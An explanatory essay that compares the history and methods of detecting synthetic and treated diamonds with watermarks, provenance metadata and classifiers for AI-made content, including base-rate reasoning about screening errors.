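# Synthetic diamond detection and what it suggests about watermarks and classifiers for AI-made content

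## How origin is tested in diamonds and in AI-made content

Diamond testers try to find out whether a gem diamond formed deep in the earth or was made in a factory, and whether anyone has since changed its colour or hidden its flaws. The diamond trade has done this testing for more than a century. The detection of AI-made content is much newer. People who do it try to find out whether a given piece of work was made by a person or by a generative model (a program that produces text, images, audio or video on request).

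In both fields, two things with different origins look alike, and someone gains by hiding which is which. A dealer who slips a synthetic diamond into a parcel of mined stones collects the mined price for it. A student hands in a model's essay as their own, or a propagandist passes off a generated picture as a photograph of a real event. Appearance doesn't reveal the origin in either case, so the examiner needs other evidence.

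Origin strongly influences a diamond's price, but knowing a picture's origin may not settle whether it is misleading. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) cites human rights organisations that trace most visual misinformation to unaltered images with a false story attached, which even a perfect test of origin would not flag.

### Natural, treated and synthetic stones

Natural and treated diamonds both come from mines, but people have changed the colour or apparent clarity of treated ones. Zwaan (2023) defines a synthetic diamond as one that has crystallised artificially in a laboratory or factory. It has the physical and chemical properties of a natural diamond but different growth structures and impurities. Sellers often prefer "laboratory-grown" or "laboratory-created", which Zwaan lists as synonyms for "synthetic". Zwaan warns that the abbreviation LGD can mislead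 and does not fit ISO 18323, the international standard for naming these stones.

A simulant is a different material, such as cubic zirconia or moissanite, that looks like diamond. According to the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which grades diamonds and researches how to identify them, trained gemologists can identify simulants easily because their chemistry and physical properties are so different from diamond's. Treated and synthetic stones are harder to identify because both are diamond.

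### How people grow diamonds

HPHT (high pressure, high temperature) growth, one of two methods of making synthetic diamond, imitates the pressure and heat deep in the earth. *Synthesis of Diamonds and Their Identification* (D'Haenens-Johansson, Butler and Katrusha, 2022) describes it in detail. The grower packs a small cell with graphite, a metal such as iron or an iron alloy, and a seed crystal of diamond. A press raises the pressure to 5 or 6 gigapascals, roughly 50,000 to 60,000 times atmospheric pressure, and a heater brings the cell to between 1,300 and 1,600 °C. The metal melts and dissolves the graphite. Because the graphite end of the cell is about 20 to 50 °C hotter than the seed end, the dissolved carbon travels through the melt and crystallizes as diamond on the cooler seed. Even very large crystals take only about two weeks to grow.

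Nitrogen is the main unwanted impurity. Air, which is 78% nitrogen, remains in the pores of the cell, and single nitrogen atoms turn the crystal yellow. To make a colourless stone, growers add a "getter", a metal such as titanium or aluminium that binds the nitrogen before the diamond can take it up.

Treaters also apply high pressure and high temperature (HPHT) to finished stones, usually at 1,900 to 2,100 °C. The heat rearranges what is already in the crystal without growing new diamond, and it can remove the brown color from certain mined diamonds. HPHT may therefore refer either to how a stone was grown or to how it was later treated.

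Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) grows diamond at low pressure, under conditions where graphite, rather than diamond, is the stable form of carbon. The grower places thin diamond plates in a chamber and feeds in hydrogen mixed with a carbon-bearing gas, typically methane, which generally makes up less than 10% of the mix. Microwaves turn the gas into a plasma, which splits hydrogen molecules into single atoms. These atoms pull hydrogen off the surface of the plate, leaving open bonds. Another hydrogen atom usually fills each open bond, but occasionally a carbon-bearing fragment attaches there and stays. Atomic hydrogen also converts stray graphite-like carbon on the surface to diamond. The plate thickens over days to months.

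CVD growers sometimes add nitrogen to speed up growth. D'Haenens-Johansson and colleagues report that about ten parts per million in the gas can nearly triple the rate. Too much nitrogen turns the diamond brown, but heating can reduce the color afterwards, so a grower may choose to grow the stone fast and treat it later.

### What the crystal records

A perfect diamond would contain only carbon atoms in a repeating lattice. In a real one, other elements occupy some of the carbon sites and some sites are empty. Gemologists call these irregularities defects, though most are unrelated to flaws a buyer could see. Breeding (2025), in *What Do Atomic Defects Tell Us About the Geologic History*, explains that defects are useful because they form and change from the moment a crystal starts growing until it leaves the ground, sometimes billions of years later. Heat, deformation and contact with radioactive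 fluids alter them, and the alterations remain.

Nitrogen gives the clearest record. It enters a growing diamond as single atoms. *Natural-Color D-to-Z Diamonds* (Eaton-Magaña, Ardon and colleagues, 2020) describes how these atoms slowly move through the lattice and form pairs at 1,100 to 1,200 °C, the temperature of the rock where most diamonds sit. The pairs later combine into groups of four around an empty site. This process takes millions to billions of years, and in most mined diamonds it stopped partway, leaving a mixture of pairs and groups of four.

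The standard classification of diamonds is based on this chemistry. Type Ia stones contain clustered nitrogen. Type Ib stones contain single nitrogen atoms and are usually strongly coloured, often yellow. Type II stones hold too little nitrogen for an infrared spectrometer to detect; gemologists call them IIb if they contain measurable boron, which can make them blue, and IIa if they don't. Breeding and Shigley (2009) write in *The “Type” Classification System of Diamonds and Its Importance in Gemology* that researchers in the 1930s noticed two groups of diamonds, one that blocked ultraviolet light below about 300 nanometres and a rarer one that let it through. Other researchers showed in 1959 that nitrogen caused the difference.

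Eaton-Magaña and colleagues measured how rare type II is among most of the diamonds on the D-to-Z colour scale, which runs from colourless to light yellow or brown, that clients sent to GIA's laboratories in 2017. Type Ia made up 99.06%, not counting the 0.09% in which all the nitrogen had reached the final, four-atom stage. Type IIa made up 0.83% and type IIb 0.02%. Clients sent in stones they thought worth grading, so the proportions may differ among cheap diamonds.

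Colourless synthetics, by contrast, are essentially all type II because of how nitrogen affects colour. Single nitrogen atoms make a stone yellow, while clusters of two or four absorb infrared light but not visible light. A mined diamond has had time for its nitrogen to cluster, so it can contain a great deal and still look colourless. A synthetic diamond is made in days or months, and at CVD temperatures the carbon and nitrogen atoms in the lattice hardly move. The practical way to make a colourless synthetic is therefore to keep nitrogen out, which makes the stone type II.

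This reflects what growers currently make and can afford to make. In 2009, Breeding and Shigley wrote that HPHT synthetics were almost all type Ib, in strong yellows and oranges; colourless ones came to dominate later. D’Haenens-Johansson and colleagues note that hotter HPHT growth can form nitrogen pairs, and that heating after growth can create other nitrogen clusters. In 2022 they judged that running large presses above 1,600 °C and 7 gigapascals would cost far more than the stones would sell for. The barrier is therefore partly physical and partly economic, and it could weaken if prices change.

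For now, a colourless stone that proves to be type Ia is very unlikely to be synthetic, and HPHT treatment cannot have made it colourless, because the process produces yellow in type Ia stones, except in the rare kind with only four-atom clusters. Breeding and Shigley conclude that such a stone usually does not need laboratory testing.

### Three kinds of evidence

Nitrogen clusters are a process trace, which is a feature that the production process unintentionally leaves in a thing. AI-made content has process traces too. A language model may use certain words unusually often, or choose the likely next word more consistently than a person would, and an image generator can leave regularities in the pixels. A classifier is a program that guesses from such traces whether AI made the content. Its developers usually train it on both AI-made and human-made examples, and it returns a score or a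 label. Process traces exist without anyone's cooperation, but anyone who changes the process may change them.

An added mark is a sign that someone deliberately puts on or in a thing to show its origin. On a diamond it may be a laser inscription, such as the words "Laboratory-Grown" on the girdle, the narrow rim between the top and bottom of the stone. The AI counterpart is a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to its output and a matching detector can find. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards institute, distinguishes watermarks, which are in the pixels or words themselves, from metadata, which is carried separately, for example in a field in the file.

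Signed metadata is also an added mark, though it is easier to remove than most. The main standard, C2PA, is named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Collomosse and Parsons, who both work at Adobe, describe how it works on an image. Software writes a list of statements about the file, such as who made it and with which tool. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the pixels that no longer matches if even one pixel changes. Then it signs both with a private key. A viewer can check that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the image. The viewer cannot check metadata that has been removed, and when Collomosse and Parsons wrote in 2024, every social media site routinely stripped it from uploads.

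Someone can remove an added mark from an item that should carry it, or forge one on an item that should not.

An outside record is information about an item, stored separately from it. A grading laboratory files each stone's weight, measurements and grades under a report number, and an examiner can compare a stone with the file. Adobe does something similar for its image generator, Firefly, by computing a "fingerprint" for many millions of generated images each day. Unlike the hash, a fingerprint is meant to survive resizing and compression and to change only when someone edits the picture. If a Firefly image later turns up without its metadata, a search for the nearest fingerprint can recover the original record, and a second program checks the candidate match in detail to rule out errors. NIST says AI services could also store their past outputs and report whether a given item is close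 to one of them, but adds that this idea has had little study.

The kinds of evidence differ in what their absence means. A diamond without an inscription may be a mined stone, a synthetic that nobody inscribed, or a synthetic whose inscription somebody polished away. An image without a watermark is ambiguous in the same way. Outside records also cover only what somebody entered. Process traces are less prone to this problem in principle, since everything was made by some process, but an examiner may no longer be able to read them.

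In practice people combine added marks, outside records and tests of the object itself. A report number on a diamond's girdle points to an outside record, and testing the crystal can confirm or contradict both. The crystal test matters because a report number can be copied. GIA's *Full Disclosure at Your Fingertips*, an advertisement for one of its instruments, describes synthetics that carried the report numbers of natural diamonds with closely similar grades and measurements. Collomosse and Parsons propose a similar process for images. A watermark carries an identifier that retrieves a record, and the fingerprint in that record has to match the image being checked. An image with a watermark copied from another image would fail that comparison.

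### Screening, identification and two kinds of error

A laboratory cannot fully examine every stone, so the trade tests diamonds in two stages. Screening is a quick test that either passes a stone as natural or refers it for identification. Identification is a full examination that determines the stone's origin from infrared spectra, images of the crystal's growth pattern, and photoluminescence, which is the light a stone gives off under a laser. The wavelengths of that light reveal particular defects.

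The laboratory needs several of these features because one alone seldom decides a case. Silicon defects are common in CVD diamonds but, according to D'Haenens-Johansson and colleagues, also occur in rare natural stones. Nickel defects are typical of many HPHT stones but also occur in some mined ones. Some instruments on the market do more than screen stones. When the first results of the ASSURE industry testing programme came out, Rapaport's *What Makes a Good Synthetics Detector?* counted five machines that could conclusively detect synthetics and six that claimed only to refer doubtful stones.

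Any such test can produce a false pass, which accepts a synthetic item as natural or human-made, or a false alarm, which flags a natural or human-made item as synthetic. When a screen refers a mined stone for laboratory testing, the false alarm is mild and causes a delay and a laboratory fee. It becomes serious only if someone treats the referral as a finding that the stone is synthetic.

The more familiar term, "false positive", usually has opposite meanings in the two fields. The Natural Diamond Council's *What is the ASSURE Program?* uses it for a synthetic or simulant that an instrument classes as diamond. The Council, a trade body for natural diamonds, reserves the bare word "diamond" for natural stones, so "diamond" is the positive result and a false positive is a false pass. Instrument makers use the term the same way. De Beers Group, for example, announced a 0% false positive rate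 for four of its instruments and explained that none had misidentified a synthetic as natural. Writers on AI detectors normally use the term for a human-made item that a detector labels AI-made.

Rapaport and JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Detectors Put to the Test* both correctly reported the results for the same eleven machines, but they used "false positive" differently. JCK applied the term to natural stones that a machine either referred for further testing or classified as synthetic, and by that definition ten of the machines produced false positives, compared with two in Rapaport's account.

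### What a referral is worth

Suppose a dealer has 10,000 colourless stones, of which 100 are undisclosed synthetics and 9,900 are mined. Market shares can't be used to estimate the real mix, because they include synthetics sold openly.

Suppose also that about 1% of the mined stones are type II, a round figure close to the GIA measurement, and that the screen refers every type II stone and passes the rest. It will refer all 100 synthetics and 99 mined stones. Only 50.3% of the 199 referrals are synthetic, so a referral alone does not establish that a stone is synthetic, even though the screen identified every stone's type correctly.

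The screen is still useful, because it passed 9,801 stones, all of them mined, and cut the laboratory's work from 10,000 examinations to 199. A pass is strong evidence that a stone is mined, while a referral is only weak evidence that it is synthetic. This imbalance comes from the mix of stones as much as from the instrument. If the screen catches every synthetic, the synthetic share of the referrals is *s* / (*s* + *r* × *m*), where *s* is the number of synthetics, *m* is the number of mined stones and *r* is the fraction of mined stones referred.

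Real instruments may refer more than 1%. The Natural Diamond Council's *DiamondProof* (2025) gives test results for a $5,500 screening device that had no false passes and referred 5.1% of natural diamonds in its main test. The Council builds its test samples to be difficult, so the referral rate in an ordinary parcel could well be lower. The table applies the 1% and 5.1% rates to three assumed mixes.

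| Undisclosed synthetics in 10,000 stones (assumed) | Synthetic share of referrals if the screen refers 1% of mined stones | Synthetic share if it refers 5.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 69% |

The chance that a referred stone is synthetic also depends on its size. Type II diamonds tend to be larger than type Ia and are most often D, the top colour grade. Eaton-Magaña and colleagues found that 40% of type IIa stones weighed more than one carat, against 21% of type Ia. Combined with the overall shares, this puts type IIa at about 1.6% of mined stones above one carat and about 0.6% of those of half a carat or less. With 100 synthetics in 10,000 stones, a referred stone would then have a 64% chance of being synthetic among the small stones, but only 39% among the large ones, which are the most expensive.

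Some of the 99 mined stones in the original example may have been treated. Of the thousands of HPHT-treated D-to-Z diamonds in GIA's files, 99.5% were type II, because that is the type the process can decolour. A laboratory that receives a referred stone therefore has to decide whether it is natural, treated or synthetic.

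## The first tests for treated and synthetic diamonds, 1904 to 1998

For most of the twentieth century, laboratories checked suspect diamonds for signs of treatment. People had been altering mined diamonds for centuries, but nobody grew a gem-quality synthetic until 1970, and few reached jewellers before the 1990s.

The oldest diamond treatment is coating. *A History of Diamond Treatments* (Overton and Shigley, 2008) describes how the Italian goldsmith Benvenuto Cellini applied a mixture of gum, oils, turpentine and lampblack to the base of a diamond belonging to Pope Paul III. He did this in front of colleagues, who said the stone's value had risen from 12,000 to 20,000 scudi. For yellowish diamonds, Cellini used indigo instead of lampblack, because blue offsets yellow.

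In the 1950s, treaters began coating diamonds with the thin fluoride films that makers of bombsights and periscopes had developed during the Second World War. A film on top of the stone could make a slightly yellow diamond look blue-white, but it also produced an obvious iridescent sheen, so treaters began coating only the underside or the girdle. An examiner with a microscope can usually find such a film by its spots, scratches and rainbow-coloured reflections. If the owner allows a destructive test, the examiner can also rub the surface with corundum powder, which scratches a film but not diamond. A film is harder to detect when it covers only a small patch or when the stones are melee, the very small diamonds that dealers trade in large parcels.

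The scratch test works only if the coating is softer than diamond. In a 1991 experiment, researchers used CVD to coat several colourless stones with a thin film of boron-bearing synthetic diamond, which turned them dark bluish grey. Overton and Shigley warn that scratching and chemical analysis might not reliably detect such a film, though they found no sign that anyone had sold stones coated this way.

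### Colouring diamonds with radiation

In 1904 the English chemist William Crookes told the Royal Society that diamonds packed in radium bromide for several months turned green or bluish green. Later researchers found that alpha particles caused the change, that the colour lay in a very shallow surface layer, and that enough heat turned it yellow or brown.

The treated stones also became radioactive and could stay so for several hundred years, which made them easy to detect. By 1938 gemologists knew that a radium-treated diamond would expose photographic film, as Moses and Shigley (2003) note in *G. Robert Crowningshield*, a tribute to the American gemologist. A Geiger counter detects the radioactivity faster. In *The Identification of Artificial Coloration in Diamond*, Scarratt (1982), who directed London's Gem Testing Laboratory, still considered the counter important for green stones.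 Because the radioactivity was also a health risk, radium colouring never became a legitimate business, and treaters soon had other sources of radiation.

The cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley in the early 1930s, accelerates charged particles. Diamonds coloured in one were radioactive only briefly, so film and Geiger counters were of little use for detecting them. However, the beam coloured only the places it struck. When it hit the area around the girdle, reflections inside the stone made the colour appear around the culet, the point at the bottom, in the shape of an open umbrella.

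The umbrella was good evidence of treatment because the cyclotron's colour zones follow the facets, whereas natural zones usually follow the planes along which the crystal grew. A cutter makes the facets, so colour that follows them must have been added after cutting. According to Scarratt, a dealer could often use an ordinary magnifying lens to tell whether a diamond had been treated.

Treaters could polish the pattern away, and newer machines did not produce it. Neutrons from a nuclear reactor pass through even a large diamond and colour it evenly. The first linear accelerators fired electrons at 0.5 to 3 million electronvolts, too weak to get through the stone, and left a thin coloured layer. Machines of the 1960s and 1970s reached 10 to 15 million electronvolts and coloured diamonds evenly. Electron beams are now the usual method, according to GIA's note on a *Very Large Artificially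 Irradiated Yellow Diamond* (2016).

G. S. Woods, who worked for a valuation company, and A. T. Collins, a physicist at King's College London, explained in the Gemmological Association of Great Britain's *The Journal of Gemmology* (1986) why treating yellowish diamonds could be profitable. Colourless diamonds command the highest prices. The price falls as a yellow tint becomes noticeable, then rises again for the rare stones that are strongly yellow. A treater could buy a cheap, tinted stone and deepen its colour. The deeper colour would also hide small cracks and inclusions, so the stone could be flawed.

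Radiation knocks carbon atoms out of position and leaves empty sites, called vacancies, which absorb red light and make the diamond look green or blue. Heating the diamond above about 500 °C lets the vacancies move. A vacancy trapped by a pair of nitrogen atoms forms a defect called H3, which absorbs blue light and turns the stone yellow. A vacancy trapped at a cluster of four nitrogen atoms forms a similar defect, H4. H3 also forms in the ground and makes some mined diamonds yellow, so neither the colour nor the presence of H3 could prove that a diamond had been treated.

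### The 595 nm line

By the early 1950s, irradiated diamonds were on sale in commercial quantities in the United States, and reactor treatment seemed undetectable. Robert Crowningshield, who ran GIA's New York laboratory, had already examined reactor-treated yellow stones with a spectroscope, which spreads light into its colours and shows the wavelengths a stone absorbs as dark lines. He saw no difference between treated and natural stones.

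In January 1956 a client sent in a yellow diamond of 19 carats, the biggest the laboratory had seen. Light travels further through a large stone, so faint absorption is easier to see. Crowningshield noticed a weak line just below 600 nm that nobody had reported in a diamond before. By the time a colleague came back from lunch, the line had disappeared. Crowningshield realised that the strong lamp had heated the stone, so he cooled it with dry ice and saw the line again.

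One stone was not enough to base a test on, so Crowningshield returned it with its colour origin "undetermined" and spent about ten months examining others for comparison. A New York dealer lent his whole stock of known treated and untreated stones. The American Museum of Natural History and Tiffany & Co. supplied diamonds whose colour was known to be natural. Crowningshield also examined hundreds of pieces of yellow rough too poor for jewellery, which nobody would have had a reason to treat. Moses and Shigley report that he and his colleagues had checked more than 10,000 yellow diamonds by the end.

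Crowningshield published the result in 1957. He put the line at 592 nm, which was later corrected to 595 nm with better instruments. According to Scarratt's summary, almost every irradiated and heated stone that Crowningshield examined showed the line. Laboratory reports soon became essential for any important yellow diamond.

### The Deepdene

The best-known failure to detect irradiation came fourteen years later and involved the Deepdene, a 104.53-carat yellow diamond named after a country estate outside Philadelphia. It probably came from South Africa in the 1890s, and its original colour was probably a dark "cape", the trade's name for the common series of yellowish diamonds. The Bok family sold it to the jeweller Harry Winston in 1954.

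In 1955 a client hired Frederick Pough, an authority on irradiating diamonds, to deepen the yellow color of a diamond. Pough irradiated the stone in a cyclotron and heated it. A slight repolishing then removed the obvious signs of treatment, including the umbrella-shaped color pattern.

Two laboratories examined the diamond before Christie's offered it for sale in 1971, and both called the colour natural. Accounts of the sale differ. Overton and Shigley write that Christie's engaged the laboratories and that the Swiss gemologist Eduard Gübelin disputed their finding after the sale. According to *Property of a Lady*, which draws on a Christie's catalogue, Frankfurt jewellers had bought the stone without a certificate in 1970 and obtained both opinions. In that version, Gübelin objected just before the auction, and Christie's did not withdraw the diamond or change the listing.

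The stone then went to the Gem Testing Laboratory in London, where Basil Anderson agreed with Gübelin. Crowningshield, who had seen the diamond before its treatment, confirmed the finding in New York. The sale collapsed and the diamond went back to its owners. Pough did not publicly admit to the treatment until the 1980s. In a 2004 interview he said he had told Gübelin about it in 1971, but a confidentiality agreement with the client had kept him from going further. In 1997 a dealer bought the Deepdene, this time with the treatment disclosed, for $715,320, or about $6,800 a carat.

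Crowningshield's line had been published more than thirteen years before the two laboratories passed the stone. Repolishing had removed only the evidence that a dealer could see with a lens. Overton and Shigley do not report which tests were run, so it is unclear whether the laboratories missed the line or never looked for it.

Crowningshield also knew what the stone had looked like before, which he could not have learned from a spectrum. Laboratories now keep that kind of information in records separate from the stone. In a case from GIA's *Lab Notes* (2013), a large green-yellow diamond had unusual spectral features that suggested it might have been irradiated. The laboratory then searched its database and found a very good match with a diamond it had tested earlier, when the colour was a less valuable brownish greenish yellow.

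### Natural stones with the same line

An exception was already known in 1957. In 1943, Anderson had seen the 595 nm line in an uncut brown diamond from what is now the Central African Republic. Natural radiation had coloured only the stone's surface, and cutting would have removed the colour, so gemologists tended to ignore the case.

Improved instruments made it harder to ignore that naturally coloured diamonds could also show the 595 nm line. By about 1980 Scarratt's laboratory was cooling diamonds to around −160 °C with nitrogen gas, which sharpens the lines in their spectra and makes weak ones visible. Under these conditions the 595 nm line appeared in a faceted green diamond whose history showed that its colour was natural. The diamond's spectrum was indistinguishable from that of a normal treated yellow stone. An unpolished part of the girdle still had brown radiation stains, but a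 cutter could easily have removed those too.

The laboratory had a similar surprise with the 637 nm line, which gemologists had reported only in treated diamonds. Scarratt found it in nine yellow type Ib stones. The line was extremely weak in each, and single nitrogen atoms clearly accounted for the colour. Scarratt reasoned that any irradiation this slight could not have affected the colour, and decided to report such stones as natural. The laboratory now considered whether there was enough of the defect to matter, instead of whether a line was present.

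Cooling diamonds made treated stones easier to detect, but it revealed traces in natural stones that earlier examiners would have passed without hesitation. Scarratt concluded that almost any absorption band that treatment could produce might also occur naturally. He estimated that a small percentage of coloured diamonds were difficult cases and expected them to become more common.

### Removing the line with heat

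The opposite problem, a treated stone without the line, became known in 1978, when Collins found that heating an irradiated diamond to about 1,000 °C destroyed the 595 nm line. The heating didn't significantly change the colour, because the line came from a by-product of the treatment that contributed little to the yellow. Woods and Collins thought that dishonest treaters might have known this for years. If they did, laboratories may have passed treated stones as untreated throughout the 1960s and 1970s, and the number can't now be determined.

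Woods and Collins then studied what happened to the defect when it broke up. They irradiated diamonds, heated them in steps, usually for an hour at each temperature, and recorded their spectra. As the 595 nm line faded, two lines grew in the near infrared, H1b at 2,024 nm and H1c at 1,936 nm. They inferred that parts of the old defect had moved through the crystal and become trapped at nitrogen clusters, producing H1b at pairs of nitrogen atoms and H1c at groups of four.

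| Heating after irradiation | Lines in the spectrum | The stone |
|---|---|---|
| About 275 °C | 595 nm line first appears | Still green or blue |
| 500 to 800 °C | 595 nm line reaches its maximum; H3 and H4 grow | Turns yellow or brown |
| About 1,000 °C | 595 nm line gone; H1b and H1c relatively strong | Colour hardly changes |
| Up to 1,325 °C | At least one of 595 nm, H1b and H1c remains | Still saleable |
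| About four hours at 1,400 °C | H1b and H1c very weak or gone | Often drab green, with graphite inside and frosted facets |

A treater could remove H1b and H1c only by ruining the gem, which made the new test much stronger than the old one. But the test relied on treaters using ordinary heating. High pressure keeps diamond from turning to graphite at the temperatures needed to remove H1b and H1c, and HPHT colour treatment reached the market in 1999.

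Woods and Collins also examined a large number of natural diamonds coloured by H3. Only one had any of the 595 nm, H1b, H1c or H4 lines. It belonged to Anderson, who had bought it before 1950 and was certain that its colour was natural. It had a clear 595 nm line and very weak H1b and H1c lines, like a diamond that had been artificially irradiated and heated to about 750 °C. Woods and Collins assumed that it had experienced milder conditions in the earth than the others.

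In their judgement, the method would be right in 99% of cases, and its mistakes would be false alarms in which a natural stone was classed as treated. They did not publish the number of natural stones examined, so a reader cannot check how precise the 99% figure is. For doubtful cases, they recommended comparing the strength of H1b and H1c with their strength in a known treated diamond, much as Scarratt had assessed the 637 nm line.

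The lines are still useful. *Treated Color Pink To Red Diamonds from Lucent Diamonds Inc*, a GIA paper on 41 stones, lists H1b and H1c among the stones' characteristic features. H1b also appears in the spectrum of a stone that GIA described in *Color Treated Green Diamond* (2019).

### Green diamonds

Most green stones cannot be judged this way, because a treater who wants green can stop after irradiation, before heating produces any of the lines in the table. Irradiation leaves vacancies in the crystal, but natural radiation does too.

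Uranium in the surrounding rock usually leaves shallow stains on a diamond. *Natural Color Green Diamonds* (2018), based on more than 50,000 stones GIA examined over a decade, reports that they are about 20 micrometres (0.02 mm) deep. Cutting typically removes the stains, and often the green colour as well. In a few natural diamonds the green runs much deeper, probably because of beta or gamma radiation. Researchers have not fully explained how this happens, partly because they have had so few of these stones to study.

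The 41-carat Dresden Green is the obvious reference stone because records of it go back to 1722, long before Crookes. Gemologists examined it in detail, hoping to find a reliable sign of natural colour. According to GIA's *Green Diamond*, they concluded that a definitive test would need more research.

In 2008 Overton and Shigley wrote that laboratories could not always determine the origin of a green diamond's colour unless they had followed the stone from rough crystal through cutting. Ten years later, GIA's much larger survey still described separating natural from treated stones as very difficult in many cases. Abduriyim (2025) compared the two again for the Gemmological Society of Japan in *Understanding and Determining the Color Origin of Green Diamonds*. Gemologists can determine the colour origin of many green diamonds, but a treated stone may have no feature that distinguishes it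 from a natural one.

Surface stains still help where they survive, and somebody has tried to imitate them. In 2019 GIA received a 6.49-carat rough natural diamond with a patchy layer of emerald-green crystals on it, as National Jeweler reported in *GIA Spots ‘Green’ Diamond with Fake Coloring*.

### Drilled and glass-filled diamonds

Other treatments make a diamond look cleaner. In the 1960s treaters began using lasers to burn a narrow channel from the surface to a dark inclusion, then bleaching or dissolving the inclusion with acid. The channel is permanent and easy to see under a microscope. A variant that appeared around 2000 uses the laser's heat to extend a crack to the surface instead. The crack looks more like natural damage, but examiners who know its features can still recognise the treatment.

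Cracks were harder to treat. A crack is visible because light bends and reflects where diamond meets air. Emerald dealers had long hidden cracks with oil, but diamond bends light so strongly that oil barely helps. Diamond's refractive index (a measure of how much a material bends light) is about 2.4. Traditional lead glass reaches at most about 1.7, but modern glasses containing lead and bismuth go well above 2. In the 1980s the Israeli dealer Zvi Yehuda began forcing this kind of glass into cracks under vacuum, which made them much less visible.

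Gemologists first described filled diamonds in 1987. According to some reports, Yehuda began selling them in 1981, which would mean that graders passed them as untreated for six years. Overton and Shigley doubt that the filling went unnoticed for so long, because graders examine diamonds closely and several parties noticed it at almost the same time in 1987.

The filling had bubbles, flow lines and a crackled texture, but the most useful sign was a flash of colour when the examiner changed the lighting. The flash occurs because refractive index varies with wavelength differently in glass and in diamond. A filler can match diamond at one colour and hide the crack there, but at other colours the indices differ and the crack reflects some light.

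Competing firms soon claimed that their fillings lacked one or another of these features, particularly the flash. When researchers checked, they could use a microscope to identify every filled stone then on the market. In 1995, one researcher suggested that the flash might be removed by using a glass whose refractive index stayed close to diamond's across the visible range without crossing it. Overton and Shigley found no evidence that any treater had successfully used such a glass.

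Glass filling and irradiation had such different histories partly because the trace left by irradiation was easier to remove. The 595 nm line had almost nothing to do with the yellow that buyers paid for, so treaters could remove it with heat. The flash came from the glass that hid the crack, so to get rid of it a treater needed a better material that would still melt and flow at a temperature the diamond could stand.

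### The first gem-quality synthetics

General Electric announced industrial diamond synthesis in 1954 and gem-quality crystals in 1970. It grew the gem-quality crystals by HPHT and lent samples to GIA, where Crowningshield described them in 1971. Some were yellow or blue. The cut colourless and near-colourless stones weighed only 0.26 to 0.30 carats, according to GIA's *Synthetic Diamonds*. All the samples contained bits of the metal they had grown in, visible under an ordinary microscope. Crowningshield also noted uneven colour and uneven fluorescence (the light a stone gives off under ultraviolet). Gemologists were still using these criteria more than thirty years later.

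The news alarmed the trade, but making the stones required a giant press, and they cost too much to sell as jewellery. In 1985 the Japanese company Sumitomo Electric began producing large yellow-brown crystals in quantity. It sold them as thin slices for conducting heat in electronics, and jewellers could not have cut useful gems from the slices. De Beers, which dominated the sale of mined diamonds, sold a similar industrial product from 1987.

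Russian growers were a more immediate source of gems. In 1990 researchers in Novosibirsk published a method that used a relatively small press and usually grew one crystal at a time. By the mid-1990s, yellow Russian synthetics were sold openly at trade shows. A few synthetics had also entered the trade without disclosure, and some growers or dealers were treating synthetics after growth to change their colour. *Two Treated Color Synthetic Red Diamonds Seen in the Trade* (1993) describes two such stones.

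A competent gemologist could identify all of these stones. De Beers researchers thought the difficulty was that laboratories normally received near-colourless diamonds for grading, and nobody would think to test their origin. If colourless synthetics became common, laboratories would have to check every stone.

### DiamondSure and DiamondView

De Beers spent about ten years preparing for that. *De Beers Natural Versus Synthetic Diamond Verification Instruments* (Welbourn, Cooper and Spear, 1996) presented two instruments, DiamondSure, which screens stones, and DiamondView, which is used to identify the ones DiamondSure refers for further testing.

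DiamondSure measures how a diamond absorbs violet light around 415 nm. This absorption comes from three nitrogen atoms next to a vacancy, a defect that forms along with the nitrogen clusters in mined diamonds. The operator places the flat top of the stone on a fibre-optic probe 4 millimetres wide. Light enters the diamond, reflects off the back facets and returns through the probe. After about four seconds, the instrument passes the stone if it detects the 415 nm line and otherwise refers it for further tests. If the stone sits badly and the light bounces off its top, the instrument refers it, so a careless measurement is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false pass.

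In the final trials, operators tested 1,808 randomly chosen natural diamonds on two instruments, which referred an average of 4.3%, or about 78 stones. In ten tests on each instrument, all 98 synthetics that De Beers had grown for research were referred every time, and so were some Russian synthetics.

| Stones tested on DiamondSure | Number | Passed | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, mixed colours and sizes | 1,808 | 95.7% | 4.3% |
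| Natural, D colour only | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| De Beers synthetics | 98 | 0 | 98 |

The 4.3% is several times the share of type II stones that Eaton-Magaña and colleagues later measured at GIA. The samples differ, but most of the referred stones were probably type Ia diamonds in which the 415 nm line was too weak to detect. The screen saved the least work on the most expensive diamonds, since it referred 12 of the 20 with the top colour grade.

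The test had no false passes among 98 stones, which rules out a false-pass rate above about 3%, but only for synthetics like those in the sample. De Beers had grown nearly all of them, some deliberately under extreme conditions. The difficulty of faking the 415 nm defect is a better reason for confidence. To create it in a nitrogen-bearing synthetic, a grower would have to heat the stone to about 2,350 °C at roughly 8.5 gigapascals. Welbourn and colleagues judged that this would wear out expensive press parts, etch the diamond badly and quite possibly break it. As with H1b and H1c, the trace was reliable because faking or removing it cost too much.

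A DiamondSure pass was evidence only about how a stone grew. Scarratt had noted in 1982 that irradiation and heating do not affect a natural diamond's 415 nm line. A yellow diamond with treated colour could therefore pass.

DiamondView makes the crystal's growth pattern visible. Natural diamonds grow mainly as octahedra, with eight triangular faces. HPHT synthetics also grow cube faces, and often small faces in other directions that nobody has seen growing flat on a natural diamond. Different kinds of face take up impurities at different rates. In yellow-brown synthetics, for instance, the regions that grew behind octahedral faces generally hold about twice as much nitrogen as those behind cube faces. These regions remain inside the stone after cutting removes the faces.

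The instrument illuminates the diamond with ultraviolet light at wavelengths below 230 nm, much shorter than those of the lamps gemologists normally use. This light has enough energy to make practically any diamond fluoresce. Diamond absorbs it so strongly that the glow comes only from just below the surface, which gives a sharp, flat picture. Natural stones typically show nested, roughly rectangular bands, sometimes with hummocky patches, while synthetics show a symmetrical arrangement of blocks around a central one. Near-colourless and blue synthetics also tend to keep glowing after the lamp goes off, which is uncommon in near-colourless natural stones.

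De Beers tried DiamondView on the same synthetics and about 150 natural diamonds, and the operators could identify every synthetic. Welbourn and colleagues published sample images of the natural stones but no error count. GIA's researchers then easily recognised eight Russian and three Sumitomo synthetics. All the synthetics came from HPHT presses, so the trials could not show how well the instrument would work on CVD diamonds.

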